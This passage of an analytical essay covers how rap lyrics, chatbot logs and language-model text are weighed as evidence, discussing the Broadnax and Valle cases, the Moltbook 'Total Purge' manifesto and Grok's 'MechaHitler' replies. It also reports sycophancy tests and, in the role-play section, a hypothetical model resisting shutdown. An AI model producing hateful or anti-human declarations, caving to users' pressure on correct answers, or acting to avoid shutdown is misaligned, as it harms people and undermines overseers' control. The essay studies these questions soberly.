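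At Vonte Skinner's trial, prosecutors read the jury many of his violent lyrics, which were about a street culture of violence and revenge. They argued that the lyrics showed his motive and intent, but did not claim that any verse described the shooting. New Jersey's highest court pointed out that nobody assumes Bob Marley shot a sheriff because he sang about it. It ruled that "fictional forms of inflammatory self-expression" are inadmissible unless specific details of the work are strongly connected to the circumstances of the crime and the work's value as evidence outweighs its prejudicial effect. Courts in Maryland and Massachusetts have since adopted the test.

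The strong-nexus test makes sense because details distinguish a guilty writer from an innocent one. Thousands of people write that they will shoot their enemies, but very few write about hiding a body in the boot of the particular car the police later search. But details are weaker evidence when the murder is well known, since anyone who has followed the news can put them into a song.

### Plans to kidnap women who were never kidnapped

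*United States v. Valle* was a harder case because the texts described the crime charged. Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, used a fetish website to discuss kidnapping, cooking and eating women he knew, including his wife. He stated on his profile that whatever he wrote was fantasy. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to kidnap, which requires a real agreement but not a kidnapping. A jury convicted him in 2013. The trial judge overturned the conspiracy conviction, and in 2015 the federal appeal court in New York upheld the judge's decision by two votes to one.

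Valle had chatted with 24 people. The government accepted that he was only role-playing with 21 but said he had made real plans with the other three. The appeal judges could not find a reliable difference between the two groups of chats. In both, Valle claimed to own things he did not have, such as a soundproof basement and an oven big enough for a person. In the "real" chats, he and his correspondents set dates for kidnappings, including three on the same day in different parts of the world. The dates passed without anyone acting on the plans or asking why nothing had happened.

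If real and imaginary plans contain the same details, those details have a likelihood ratio of about 1. That leaves only the base rate, and by the government's own count, seven in eight of Valle's correspondents were sharing a fantasy. The chats also don't show that the writer endorsed what he wrote, because "I will kidnap her on Monday" commits him to nothing if both people understand it as part of a story.

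Judge Chester Straub dissented because he thought the jurors were entitled to believe that the three plans were real. They had also heard that, outside the chats, Valle looked up a woman in a police database, searched online for how to make chloroform, and met one of the women he had written about for lunch, with his family. This is a better argument than any based on the chats alone. But someone who enjoys detailed fantasies about real people might do all of this too, and Valle never obtained any chloroform, rope or basement. The majority was right to overturn the conviction, though one such purchase might have justified a different result.

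### James Broadnax

In Valle's case, judges had to decide whether words proved a crime. Texas prosecutors used James Broadnax's lyrics at the sentencing stage, after a jury had found him guilty, when the issue was whether he should be sentenced to death.

On 19 June 2008, two robbers attacked Stephen Swan, 26, and Matthew Butler, 28, who produced Christian music, outside Butler's recording studio in Garland, near Dallas. One or both of the robbers shot them. Police found James Broadnax in Texarkana driving one victim's car, and arrested him and his cousin, Demarius Cummings. Both were 19. In jail, both told reporters that Broadnax was the gunman. Broadnax said "I pulled the trigger" in an interview that the Associated Press quotes, and he told a Dallas television reporter that he didn't think he had a conscience, according to CBS News' *Execution of James Broadnax to continue after Supreme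 Court denies petition* (2026).

The jury that convicted Broadnax of capital murder in 2009 saw recordings of interviews that his lawyers say he gave while high on PCP. After such a conviction, Texas jurors must consider whether the defendant will probably commit more violence. The ban on character evidence gives the defendant little protection at this stage, because jurors have to decide what kind of person he is and what he is likely to do.

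Prosecutors showed the jurors Broadnax's notebooks. *Prosecutors used rap lyrics to help sentence a man to death* (Sherman and Lauer, 2026) reports that he had filled them with lyrics, thoughts and job leads, and that prosecutors picked out lyrics they said referred to gangs and shootings, though the job leads were also evidence about his future. The rapper Travis Scott, whose legal name is Jacques Webster, later supported Broadnax's appeal. His *Brief of Amicus Curiae Jacques Bermon Webster II* (2026) says that prosecutors called Broadnax dangerous simply because he wrote "gangster rap". This is one side's summary of the trial, but according to Broadnax's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2026), Texas did not deny encouraging jurors to draw that conclusion.

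The lyrics can have added very little to a careful prediction. Suppose 30 percent of young men who had committed such a murder would be violent again. Suppose also that, among those who write rap, 70 percent of the violent ones and 60 percent of the others write about robbery and murder. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so finding such lyrics raises the probability of further violence from 30 to 33 percent. Jurors had also just convicted Broadnax of a double murder and watched him say he felt no remorse, and his notebooks added almost nothing to that evidence.

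The lyrics could still have done great harm. Readers judge the same violent words more severely when they think the words are rap, and the jury was almost entirely white. Prosecutors had removed all seven potential black jurors before the trial judge reinstated one. The Texas Observer's *A Looming Execution Raises Questions of Race, Responsibility, and Rap* reports that a prosecutor's note on one man's questionnaire read, "Only concern … age + race." Rule 403 is meant for weak evidence with a high risk of prejudice, and verses about not caring in a teenager's notebook are a clear example.

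Higher courts never fully addressed Broadnax's claim about the lyrics. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals had overturned another man's conviction in 2024, in *Hart v. State*, saying, "We don't convict people for murder simply because they have written lyrics about murder." But in November 2025 it dismissed Broadnax's claim without considering whether the lyrics had made his sentence unfair, because he had not met the state's procedural rules. The Dallas County District Attorney's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) relied on those rules at the U.S. Supreme Court. Prosecutors also argued that Texas law allows evidence of a defendant's reputation at sentencing, and that Broadnax should have raised the issue in earlier appeals. On 27 April 2026, the justices refused without comment to hear his appeals about the lyrics and the jury, according to KERA News' *U.S. Supreme Court denies James Broadnax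 death row appeals* (2026). Their refusal does not mean they approved of the prosecutors' actions.

By then there was a more basic doubt about whether Broadnax had shot the men at all. On 11 March, Cummings had signed a statement saying that he had shot both men and had persuaded Broadnax to take the blame because Broadnax had almost no criminal record. Cummings, who was serving life without parole, said he decided to speak after learning that Broadnax, his cousin, had an execution date.

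Broadnax's lawyers pointed out that investigators had found Cummings's DNA on the gun and on one of the victims, but not Broadnax's. This is weaker evidence than the *Texas Observer* suggests when it says that the DNA contradicted Broadnax's original story. Cummings said that he had obtained the gun and planned the robbery, so his DNA could have been in both places whoever fired, and people can fire a gun without leaving detectable DNA. Butler's mother called Cummings's confession a lie. He was already in prison for life, so one would expect the same confession whether he was guilty and had a bad conscience or was innocent and trying to save his cousin.

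One or both of the two cousins' confessions must have been false, at least in part. Both men presented their confessions as true first-person accounts of a particular crime, which makes them far better testimony than any lyric, but nobody could tell from the words alone which to believe. A court could have questioned Cummings under oath and compared his account with the physical evidence, but the state court would not consider his confession. Jim Marcus, a law professor quoted in KERA News' *Texas appeals court says another man's confession not enough* (2026), explained that the judges had applied limits on repeated appeals and had not found that the claim lacked merit.

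All seven members of the Texas parole board voted against mercy. On 30 April the Supreme Court refused a last request for a delay, and Texas executed Broadnax that evening. He said before he died that he was innocent and had prayed for the victims' families to forgive him.

### Seven hundred cases against four

Broadnax was one of many defendants whose lyrics reached a jury. Erik Nielson, co-author of *Rap on Trial*, has found roughly 700 American cases involving rap lyrics. The journalist Jaeah Lee searched for cases since 1950 involving lyrics from any other genre and found four. Judges threw out three of those, and a court later overturned the conviction in the fourth.

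These totals can't be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many defendants wrote lyrics, how often the police found them, or how often prosecutors decided not to use them. Most trials produce no published opinion, so researchers rely on appeals and press reports, and journalists are more likely to notice a famous rapper than an unknown country singer. Different search methods can also produce different totals. Campbell and Blaisus give two totals for a single study of cases from the 2010s, 160 in one place and 211 in another, with different end dates. Nielson's total also includes people who rapped words that somebody else had written.

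Some of the difference probably comes from the music itself. Anyone with a notebook or a phone can make rap, and rappers often name real streets and rivals, which gives prosecutors more to use. But for this to explain the whole difference, defendants would have to produce about 175 times as many usable lyrics in rap as in all other genres combined. That is hard to believe, because country singers have also sung about murder for a century. The counts are good evidence that prosecutors treat rap differently, though they don't show how many of the 700 decisions were wrong.

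### Why prosecutors want lyrics

Prosecutors can reply that they use defendants' words in every kind of case. If Greene had described killing his wife in an email, no one would have objected to its use as evidence, and it would be odd to give him more protection because he described it in rhyme. Rappers also often insist that they are telling the truth. In one Californian case, the defendant had rapped that there was "nothing fake" in his songs and admitted that at least half of the lyrics in question concerned the crimes he was charged with. But claims of authenticity also help sales, so most of them prove little.

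A song can also be the crime itself. Jamal Knox recorded a rap that named two Pittsburgh police officers who were due to testify against him and described killing them. The song was posted online, and Pennsylvania's highest court upheld his conviction for making threats and intimidating witnesses, which was based on the song. Prosecutors also sometimes use music videos as evidence of facts that don't depend on the lyrics. In a New York robbery case, a video showed the defendant driving the Mercedes that robbers later used, which helped prove that he had access to the car, whether or not the lyrics were true.

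These are good arguments against banning lyrics as evidence altogether, but they don't justify using a general boast about violence to show that a man is violent. Prosecutors did that with Baker and, according to Broadnax's lawyers, with Broadnax too.

### New laws and fourteen questions

California passed the first law on using creative work as evidence in 2022. Judges there must assume that a creative work has little value as evidence of real events unless its author made it close to the time of the crime, it is sufficiently similar to the crime, or it contains details that were not public. They must also consider whether it could stir up racial bias, and must decide whether to admit it before the jury hears it. Louisiana's law bars creative work as evidence of character, which the ordinary rules already did, but also requires prosecutors to give notice when they want to use it for another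 purpose. On 9 April 2026, Maryland became the third state to pass such legislation. Lucius Outlaw, a law professor, told Sherman and Lauer that Maryland's law requires a factual connection between the work and the charge.

The Californian law still lets jurors hear lyrics that are useful evidence. A man named Hands filmed himself singing along to songs about finding and killing a member of a rival gang, while pointing a gun at the camera. About half an hour later he shot four people in a park. He claimed self-defence. Hands had not written the songs, but the timing and the gun made it much more likely that he was looking for a fight. In 2025 an appeal court agreed that jurors could see the video.

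Other legislators want stricter rules. A New York bill, which passed the state senate but not the assembly, would have required prosecutors to show by clear and convincing evidence that a work had a literal meaning and referred to specific facts of the crime. A New Jersey proposal would have banned defendants' creative work entirely. Campbell and Blaisus oppose both. They note that Greene rapped about a sword when he had used a kitchen knife, so a judge applying the New York bill might have excluded his song as figurative. But a sensible judge would probably see that the song described a literal killing despite the change of weapon. Their objection to the New Jersey proposal is stronger, because a complete ban could let people use verse to intimidate witnesses.

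Campbell and Blaisus propose fourteen questions for judges to consider about rap lyrics, eight on probative value and six on prejudice. Judges would ask who wrote the lyrics, when and for whom, what they meant to the writer, how closely they resemble the crime, and whether other evidence already proves the same point. They would also consider research on how jurors react to rap, and whether cutting the offensive parts or instructing the jury would reduce the prejudice. The questions about authorship and meaning correspond to origin and endorsement, the first two steps in the argument from testimony.

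A judge who worked through the list honestly would probably have kept out Broadnax's notebooks. But nothing compels judges to use the list that way, and Campbell and Blaisus themselves say that some have admitted prejudicial rap with little analysis. Appeal judges usually defer to the trial judge, and may let a conviction stand after a mistake if the other evidence was strong. California's law therefore seems better. It covers many of the same questions but also has judges assume that a song is not a factual account until someone gives them a reason to think it is.

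### ChatGPT logs and the Palisades Fire

Most of these laws and cases concern songs, but prosecutors now also use what people type to chatbots. A chat log may look like better evidence than a lyric because the user was not performing for an audience. The company's records can usually show which account sent a message and when. But many prompts don't assert anything. Someone who asks for a picture of a burning city is giving an instruction, and someone who asks about poisons may be writing a detective story. The replies are the chatbot's words, so they can show what the user read but not what he thought.

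Investigators can also choose from a large number of messages. If an innocent person has sent a chatbot 5,000 prompts, and each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning fire, the chance that at least one does is more than 99 percent. If the police later suspect him of arson, they will almost certainly find something to show the jury. Jurors can judge its value only if they know how much else the investigators read and how many other people write similar things.

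Jonathan Rinderknecht's two trials show how differently prosecutors can use such logs. Federal prosecutors accused him of starting a fire in the hills above Los Angeles just after midnight on 1 January 2025. Firefighters thought they had put it out, but investigators concluded that it had smouldered underground and flared up on 7 January as the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people and destroyed thousands of buildings. The original complaint said that about six months before the fire, he had asked ChatGPT for a picture of a burning forest, a fleeing crowd, and poor people outside a gate while the rich laughed on the other side.

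At the first trial, prosecutors used Rinderknecht's ChatGPT logs to show that he was angry. The jury deadlocked, with ten of the twelve jurors favouring acquittal. At the second trial, prosecutors relied more on location data, and the jury convicted him in November 2026.

The prosecutors also changed the charges, the testimony and the experts between the trials, and a different jury heard the second case. Any of these changes could have affected the result, and a verdict doesn't show which evidence persuaded the jurors. The two trials are therefore not enough to conclude that jurors distrust chat logs and trust phone evidence.

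The two kinds of evidence are also useful for different questions. Many people in Los Angeles are angry, but very few of them were on that hillside after midnight, so location data are much better for identifying who could have started the fire. They can't show whether he did it on purpose. Anger is relevant to that question, but a general resentment of the rich is weak evidence of an intention to burn a particular hillside, for the same reason that women's general attitudes to birth control were a poor predictor of whether they would take the pill.

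At the second trial, prosecutors still used one question from the ChatGPT logs, presenting it as an attempt to build an alibi. The complaint says that, soon after the fire began, Rinderknecht asked whether a person is at fault if a fire starts because of their cigarettes, and investigators thought he was trying to create an innocent explanation. This question is much more specific than a picture of a burning forest, and its timing connects it with the fire. An arsonist might well ask it to leave a misleading record, but a smoker who feared he had started a fire by accident might well ask it too.

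## Whose view a language model's text expresses

The user's questions in a ChatGPT log can be evidence about the user, but it is unclear whether the replies express anyone's view. The same doubt applies to "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", which the account "evil" posted on Moltbook in January 2026. Readers who take it as an AI system's testimony assume that the content came from the system (origin) and that the system put it forward as its own view (endorsement). Both assumptions are harder to establish for a language model than for Les Knight.

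### Who could have written the manifesto

The manifesto's main complaint is that humans have used AI systems as slaves. The Standard quotes its answer: "We are not tools. We are the new gods." The two middle articles are titled "Shatter The Cage" and "The Final Deletion". According to The Express Tribune, the post received tens of thousands of upvotes but few replies.

The upvotes are poor evidence that other agents agreed. In *Moltbook: After The First Weekend*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) found that a post by an account linked to a cryptocurrency had 316,416 upvotes. He didn't think the forum had that many agents, so he concluded that somebody had found a way to inflate the score.

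The simplest way for a person to post on Moltbook was to tell an agent what to write, but the security firm Wiz found that anyone could also post directly to the site without an agent. The site had no way to check whether a person or a program had written a post (Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*). Wiz's researchers also found a key in the site's public code that gave access to the whole database, including every agent's credentials. Fortune (2026) reported that a technically capable outsider could use these credentials to pose as any agent on the site, and 404 Media reported the same flaw. Wiz also confirmed that it could rewrite other people's posts by editing one.

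Moltbook closed the last of these holes at about 1 a.m. UTC on 1 February. People were already sharing the manifesto on 31 January, so someone other than the owner of "evil" could have written or altered it.

People wrote some of the forum's most famous posts. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy shared one that called for private spaces where humans could not watch, and MIT Technology Review later found that a person pretending to be a bot had written it (Business Today, 2026). Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked into the three most viral screenshots on the same theme. He linked two to people marketing messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist (Live Science's *What is Moltbook?*). These checks show that fakes could spread widely, but none concerned the manifesto.

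### What the timing of posts can show

Li, of Tsinghua University, measured how irregularly each account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. The agents' software normally wakes them at intervals of four hours or more, so an agent might post at gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 5 hours, which gives a score of 0.11. Someone who prompts an agent four times in an evening and again the next day might produce gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 15 hours. The average gap is the same, but the score is 1.35. Li took scores below 0.5 as signs of automatic posting and scores above 1 as signs of human influence.

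An agent can get a high score without any human influence. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that agents also wake when another account mentions them, that an owner's laptop may shut down, and that an agent may check the forum and post nothing. Suppose an agent checks every four hours, posts at five checks in a row, skips six and then posts again. The gaps between its posts are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 28 hours, and the score is 1.09. Li's method would count this agent as human-influenced even if its owner had not intervened.

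The first account to post anti-human material had an ambiguous score of 0.88, so Li's argument about those posts relies mainly on their decline from 0.43 to 0.06 percent after the shutdown. Owners then had to log their agents in again by hand, and Li reasoned that this would make posts that depended on human effort rarer.

But Li also reports that human-run agents came back first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing. If people were behind the anti-human posts, many of those posts should have appeared in those hours. In an earlier version of the study, with data up to 5 February, the share after the restart was 0.14 percent (Li), while the figure of 0.06 percent comes from data up to 10 February. Unless Li changed how he counted, the posts kept getting rarer after owners had had days to log back in, as one would expect if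 they were a joke that people were tiring of.

Other subjects also declined. Claims of consciousness became 2.5 times rarer, and talk of "my human" 3.9 times rarer. Li attributes the second decline to an interruption in the site's topic suggestions. His dates are unreliable, since the start and end times he gives for the 44-hour shutdown are 68 hours apart. If he used the earlier start time, the "before" figures leave out a day of heavy posting. He finished the first version within two weeks of the forum's launch and warned that errors might remain.

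The best guess is still that humans were involved in much of this material. For instance, Li found 118 identical posts containing the words "No more humans", all from accounts that posted at very irregular intervals. But he identified anti-human posts by keywords such as "obsolete" and "humans are", and the earlier version of his study never mentions "evil". Nobody has published that account's instructions or said which model it ran on, so the manifesto's origin is still unexplained.

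### What the prompt supplied

Even perfect timing data would show only who triggered a post. An owner can tell an agent to post immediately but let the model choose the subject, or can describe a villain in the agent's configuration file and never edit the file again. In the second case the posts will appear at regular intervals, but the hostility will be the owner's idea. To establish a post's origin, we therefore need to know who chose its message as well as who triggered it.

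Alexander searched for owners who had disclosed their prompts and found only a few, most of whom had told their agents something like "go viral" or "post something provocative". Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes Cobus Greyling, who works for a company that develops such agents: "nothing happens without explicit human direction." This is true of setting up an account, but an owner who tells an agent to go viral hasn't told it to write about exterminating anyone. If "evil" had received only that instruction, the idea would have come from the model, probably through science fiction in its training data.

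*No Agent's Land*, an annotated reprint of *When Agents Talk*, uses the term "delegated agency" for this arrangement. A person gives the agent instructions, but the agent then keeps posting and responding to other agents, which may lead to results that nobody chose.

The more a prompt explains a text, the less the text shows about the model. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 ordinary agents would write a call for extermination if told to, 20 would if told to be provocative, and none would if told to report the weather. Such a call would be alarming if the prompt had asked for a weather report, but if the prompt had asked for the call itself, it would be about as informative as an assigned essay is about its writer's views.

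### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a thread about a post that celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods, Grok remarked on the Jewish-sounding surname of the post's supposed author. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with such people, Grok named Hitler. There is no serious doubt that a language model wrote these replies.

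Four days later, xAI apologised and published an explanation. An update had restored old instructions to Grok's prompt for 16 hours. The company tested Grok with and without particular lines and traced the problem to a few of them. Those lines were instructions to speak bluntly and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to repeat the extremist views it found in threads. The company said the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

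That last claim goes too far. None of the lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so they did not describe a hateful character for Grok to play. The hatred came partly from users' posts and partly from whatever the model had learned. xAI's tests could show that Grok behaved better without the instructions, but not that the instructions were enough to produce the hatred on their own. To find out how much the model contributed, xAI could have given several other models the same instructions and threads. If most of them had praised Hitler too, the posts would have been weak evidence about Grok in particular.

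Musk attributed the posts to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts", which is a claim about its disposition. A careful reader of the posts could have reached a similar conclusion, that Grok, when told to match the tone of a thread, would write antisemitic replies in threads that were already antisemitic. This claim is narrower than "Grok hates Jews", but it was reason enough to take the system offline.

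### Is anybody speaking?

One response to both episodes is that no one was speaking. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe a language model as a system that stitches words together according to how they combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". Readers find meaning in the text because people understand language by imagining someone trying to tell them something.

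On this account, there is never anyone to endorse a model's text. The text can still do harm. Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned that extremists could fill message boards with generated posts to make their movement look popular. These researchers would treat Grok's posts as evidence about its training data and of its makers' carelessness.

Critics reply that models learn more than which words go together. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model usually predicted moves that were legal in the new position. The model had apparently learned something about the board as well as the lists.

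A defender of the parrot account can answer that a chess program also represents a board, and no one thinks it is communicating. This is a good answer about communication, but it abandons the claim that the words have no connection with what they describe. It also gives little reason to worry less about conduct, because an agent's text can include commands that software carries out, and a command to delete a hospital's records works whether or not anyone meant it.

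### Playing a part

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds compare a chatbot to an actor improvising a part. They use the game of twenty questions to show the limits of this comparison. A person playing the game picks an object and then answers questions about it, but a model may answer without having picked one. If the model says at the end that the object was a mouse, and the user regenerates that answer, the object may become a hamster, which also fits the earlier answers. Likewise, at any point in a conversation, the model could continue as any of several characters who fit what has been said so far.

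If this is right, a first-person sentence describes a character, and readers should ask what prompted the model to write as that character. An agent called "evil" on a forum for machines has a strong cue to write like a film villain. A chatbot that has to match the tone of a thread full of racists has a strong cue to write like them.

Shanahan and colleagues emphasise that behaviour can be dangerous even when it is role play. A model playing a character who fears being shut down might send real emails to prevent it. Alexander similarly argues that it hardly matters that a man is acting if he plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair so faithfully that he recruits a horde and overthrows the mayor.

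An actor also speaks for himself offstage, which makes this account difficult to apply to a model. If everything a model writes is a part, including its polite answers to everyday questions, then calling a villain a part gives us no reason to discount what the villain says. Shanahan and colleagues can reply that some parts are much easier to bring out than others, and that a model that plays a villain only when a user asks for one differs from a model that does so when a user asks for a recipe. That reply is sensible, but readers then need to know which part the model plays when nobody has assigned one.

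### The character that training selects

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, proposes in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that a language model learns from human writing to simulate a huge range of characters, and that fine-tuning then selects and refines one of them, a helpful assistant. Anthropic suggests that people can predict much of a chatbot's behaviour by asking what sort of character the assistant is.

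On this account, an opinion the assistant gives in its own voice can be close to testimony. It may reveal values that also affect how the assistant writes code or handles a user's money. A villain's speech the assistant writes for a story reveals little about those values, though what it agrees to write may reveal something.

The assistant may be less stable than this suggests. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) measured how far three openly available models moved from their usual persona during long conversations. The models stayed close to it when coding, but tended to drift from it in conversations that resembled therapy or in which the user pressed them about their own nature. An opinion a model expresses at the start of a conversation may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do a hundred messages later.

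But people also behave out of character under pressure, and we still describe them as kind or honest. Lu and colleagues also made the models less likely to give harmful answers by keeping their internal activity within its normal range, which suggests that the usual persona is a real feature of these models. Anthropic leaves open a more serious possibility, that the persona doesn't account for everything about the model. The underlying network might have goals that the assistant never expresses, and asking the assistant about them would be useless.

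### Beliefs that explain behaviour

Some philosophers would approach the question by looking at what the system does. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world by the standards of several leading theories. They think it is still an open question whether models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

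In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers says that a system "quasi-believes" something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it, whether or not it is conscious. Because the same model may be holding many conversations at once, as different characters, he prefers to attribute quasi-beliefs to something closer to a single continuing conversation. If he is right, a hostile statement in one conversation is only indirect evidence about the others.

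Alexander suggests a practical test of this kind. Suppose an agent complains on Moltbook that it hates working on its owner's cryptocurrency site. The next day, the owner tells it to make money by working on either a cryptocurrency site or an online shop. If agents that had complained chose the shop more often than agents that had not, "it dislikes cryptocurrency work" would be a useful description. If the complaint made no difference, the agent probably complained only to have something to post.

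One worry is that this makes beliefs and desires too easy to attribute. We can interpret a thermostat as believing that the room is cold, and a model playing a villain as wanting to enslave humanity. Defenders can reply that we should attribute a belief or desire only when doing so predicts more than a simpler explanation would. Knowing that the user asked for a villain is enough to predict both the speech and its end when the user changes the subject, so there is no need to add a desire to enslave humanity. Applying this standard takes many observations, so a screenshot of one post is not enough.

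### Whether an AI system can assert something

Even a system with beliefs might be unable to assert them. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue in "AI Assertion" (2025) that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the people it deals with can sanction it. They include the second condition because they see assertion as a social practice in which people hold one another to account.

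A model that has only learned to continue documents fails the first requirement, a descriptive function, since it will continue a fairy tale as readily as a weather report. Training a model to be accurate may give its answers this function. But Butlin and Viebahn think such a model still fails the second requirement, because it loses nothing when a user calls it a liar, whereas a friend who lies to you can lose your trust, which she values.

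Developers retrain models that give false answers. This may count as a sanction if a user's complaint leads to the retraining, but most complaints lead to nothing. Moltbook's agents had public scores that other agents could lower. A lower score is a sanction only if it matters to the agent, and there is little evidence that it does. The case that models can be sanctioned would be stronger for an agent that kept its memories and worked to protect its reputation.

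Butlin and Viebahn add that people can use AI systems to make assertions by proxy. A case involving Air Canada shows how this might work. The airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a British Columbia tribunal held the company responsible and ordered it to pay him. An owner who configures an agent to call for extermination, and knows that readers will take the call seriously, is in a similar position to Air Canada.

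If Butlin and Viebahn are right, a chatbot's answer is never testimony in the strict sense. It may still be informative, as a thermometer reading is. How informative it is depends on how reliably it varies with the disposition the reader cares about.

### One model, three requests

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a persuasive essay arguing that AI systems should govern the world. Next she asks it to voice Maximus, a supercomputer in her novel who explains to his prisoners why he deserves to rule them. The chatbot does both well. When she then asks what it thinks, it answers that people should be able to remove whoever governs them, so it would not want AI systems to rule.

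| Account | The essay | Maximus's speech | The answer to "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody speaks | Words that fit the request | Words that fit the request | Words that fit the question |
| The model plays parts | The part of an essayist | The part of a villain | The part of an assistant |
| Training selects an assistant | The assistant's work for a user | A character whom the assistant voices | The assistant's stated view |
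| Belief explains behaviour | Explained by the request | Explained by the request | A possible belief, to compare with other behaviour |

None of the four accounts supports treating the essay or the speech as the model's own view. If nearly every model would write them on request, the fact that this one did is weak evidence of its dispositions, just as an essay assigned to a whole class is weak evidence about whoever wrote it. The essay is still a sample of how the model argues for a position, and it would be stronger evidence if the model had added something the student hadn't asked for, such as advice on disabling a data centre's alarms.

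Her last question is more useful, but mostly if the answer is alarming. Suppose that one model in a hundred would help an AI system take power. Developers train their models not to say that AI should rule, so perhaps only 20 percent of these dangerous models would say it, compared with 1 percent of the rest. That answer would have a likelihood ratio of 20 and would raise the probability of danger from 1 percent to about 17 percent. The reassuring answer would have a ratio of about 0.8 and would hardly change the probability. Experiments are needed to determine how closely models' descriptions of themselves match their conduct.

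Even an answer in a model's own voice may express a view that came from elsewhere. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4. The programmer Simon Willison asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and saw that it searched X for Elon Musk's posts on the subject before answering. Users who could not see the search would have taken a view found in Musk's posts for the model's own. xAI said Grok 4 had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion, and so had looked for what Musk or the company might have said. The company then instructed it to form its own view.

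### How developers draw the line

Developers have written rules about when a model speaks for itself. The constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values that Anthropic wants it to have, applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions. Claude is not lying when it writes a persuasive essay, argues an assigned side or plays a role the user has set up. It can also explain what a tarot card means without vouching for it, because the context makes clear that it is answering within the practice of tarot. The student's essay and Maximus's speech would therefore be performative, and the answer to her last question would be sincere. Claude may keep its opinions on divisive political questions to itself, but it should not claim to hold opinions it doesn't.

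OpenAI's *Model Spec* reaches similar results and would also allow the essay and the villain, but it puts less weight on kinds of assertion and more on what the model does by default and what people have asked it to do. By default, the model should not mislead users, but a user can ask it to bluff in a game. On contested subjects, it should take an objective point of view unless someone asks it to argue for a position.

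Anthropic and OpenAI differ more on how a model should answer "What do you think?" Anthropic expects Claude to have views and to report them truthfully if it shares them. OpenAI steers its models towards setting out the evidence and the main positions. If ChatGPT gives a balanced survey of arguments about rule by AI, it is following its instructions, and readers learn little about which side it would favour. An evasive answer from Claude is slightly more informative, though Claude may also decline to take sides.

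These documents describe what the companies want, which a model may not have fully learned. They also work best in a private conversation, where the person who asked for the villain also reads his speech. On Moltbook, an owner could set up a villain in a file that nobody else saw. The owner would understand the resulting manifesto as a performance, but the other agents and the journalists would see only an account called "evil" announcing the end of humanity.

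## What language models say about themselves and what they do

The student's chatbot said, in its own voice, that it would not want AI systems to rule. If nobody had put this answer in its prompt and it was giving its own view, as far as a language model can, then the first two steps of the argument from testimony hold. The student still doesn't know whether the answer is accurate or whether the model would act on it.

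Researchers can test these last two steps more thoroughly on a model than on a person, because they can put the same model into the same situation hundreds of times. In the clearest tests, researchers ask a model to predict its own behaviour. A model could accurately say that it values honesty and still lie under pressure, but if it says that it would lie in 5 out of 100 such situations, researchers can check that prediction by counting how often it lies.

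### Would you give in?

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' predictions with their behaviour in nine evaluations, which are standard sets of test situations. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three more capable ones: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran the three more capable models with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made twelve entries in all.

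In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answers multiple-choice exam questions, and a user then insists that a different option is right. Each exam subject is one *condition*, and its rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer. Blandfort and Pawar asked the models to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual rates. A high correlation means that a model tended to predict higher rates for the subjects in which it abandoned correct answers more often, even if its predictions were too high or too low overall. A model that predicted the same rate for every subject scored zero.

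When asked how often it would give in, Meta's Llama 3.3 predicted 0 percent for every subject. Its predictions improved when it was given the exact exam questions, reaching a correlation of +0.20 with its behaviour, which seems to show a little self-knowledge.

But some subjects are harder than others for nearly every model, and a model may give up an answer more easily when its confidence is low. Llama's prediction that it would give in more often on law than on geography could therefore be right without drawing on any information specific to Llama. The average behaviour of the other models had a correlation of +0.37 with Llama's, which made it a better guide to Llama's behaviour than Llama's own predictions.

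Blandfort and Pawar therefore asked every question again about "capable AI agents in general". If a model has information specific to itself, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better than its answers about AI agents do. The table gives average results across the nine evaluations, or across eight of them for the two rows that use the model's own record.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
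|---|---|
| A description of the situation, asked about itself | +0.04 |
| The same description, asked about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's own record in other conditions | +0.19 |
| The same record, read by a different model | +0.28 |
| The exact test items, asked about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items, asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items, other models' answers about *themselves* | +0.35 |
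| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

A model given only a description could predict almost nothing about where it would misbehave. Giving it the exact items helped, but it then predicted its own behaviour just as well when asked about AI agents in general as when asked about itself. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be chance. Blandfort and Pawar also found that answers based on the exact items correlated almost as strongly with the behaviour of other models (+0.25) as with the behaviour of the model that gave them (+0.27).

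The more capable models showed no clear advantage in describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their self-reports scored only 0.02 higher than the smaller models', though the uncertainty was too large to rule out a modest improvement.

### Where models differ most

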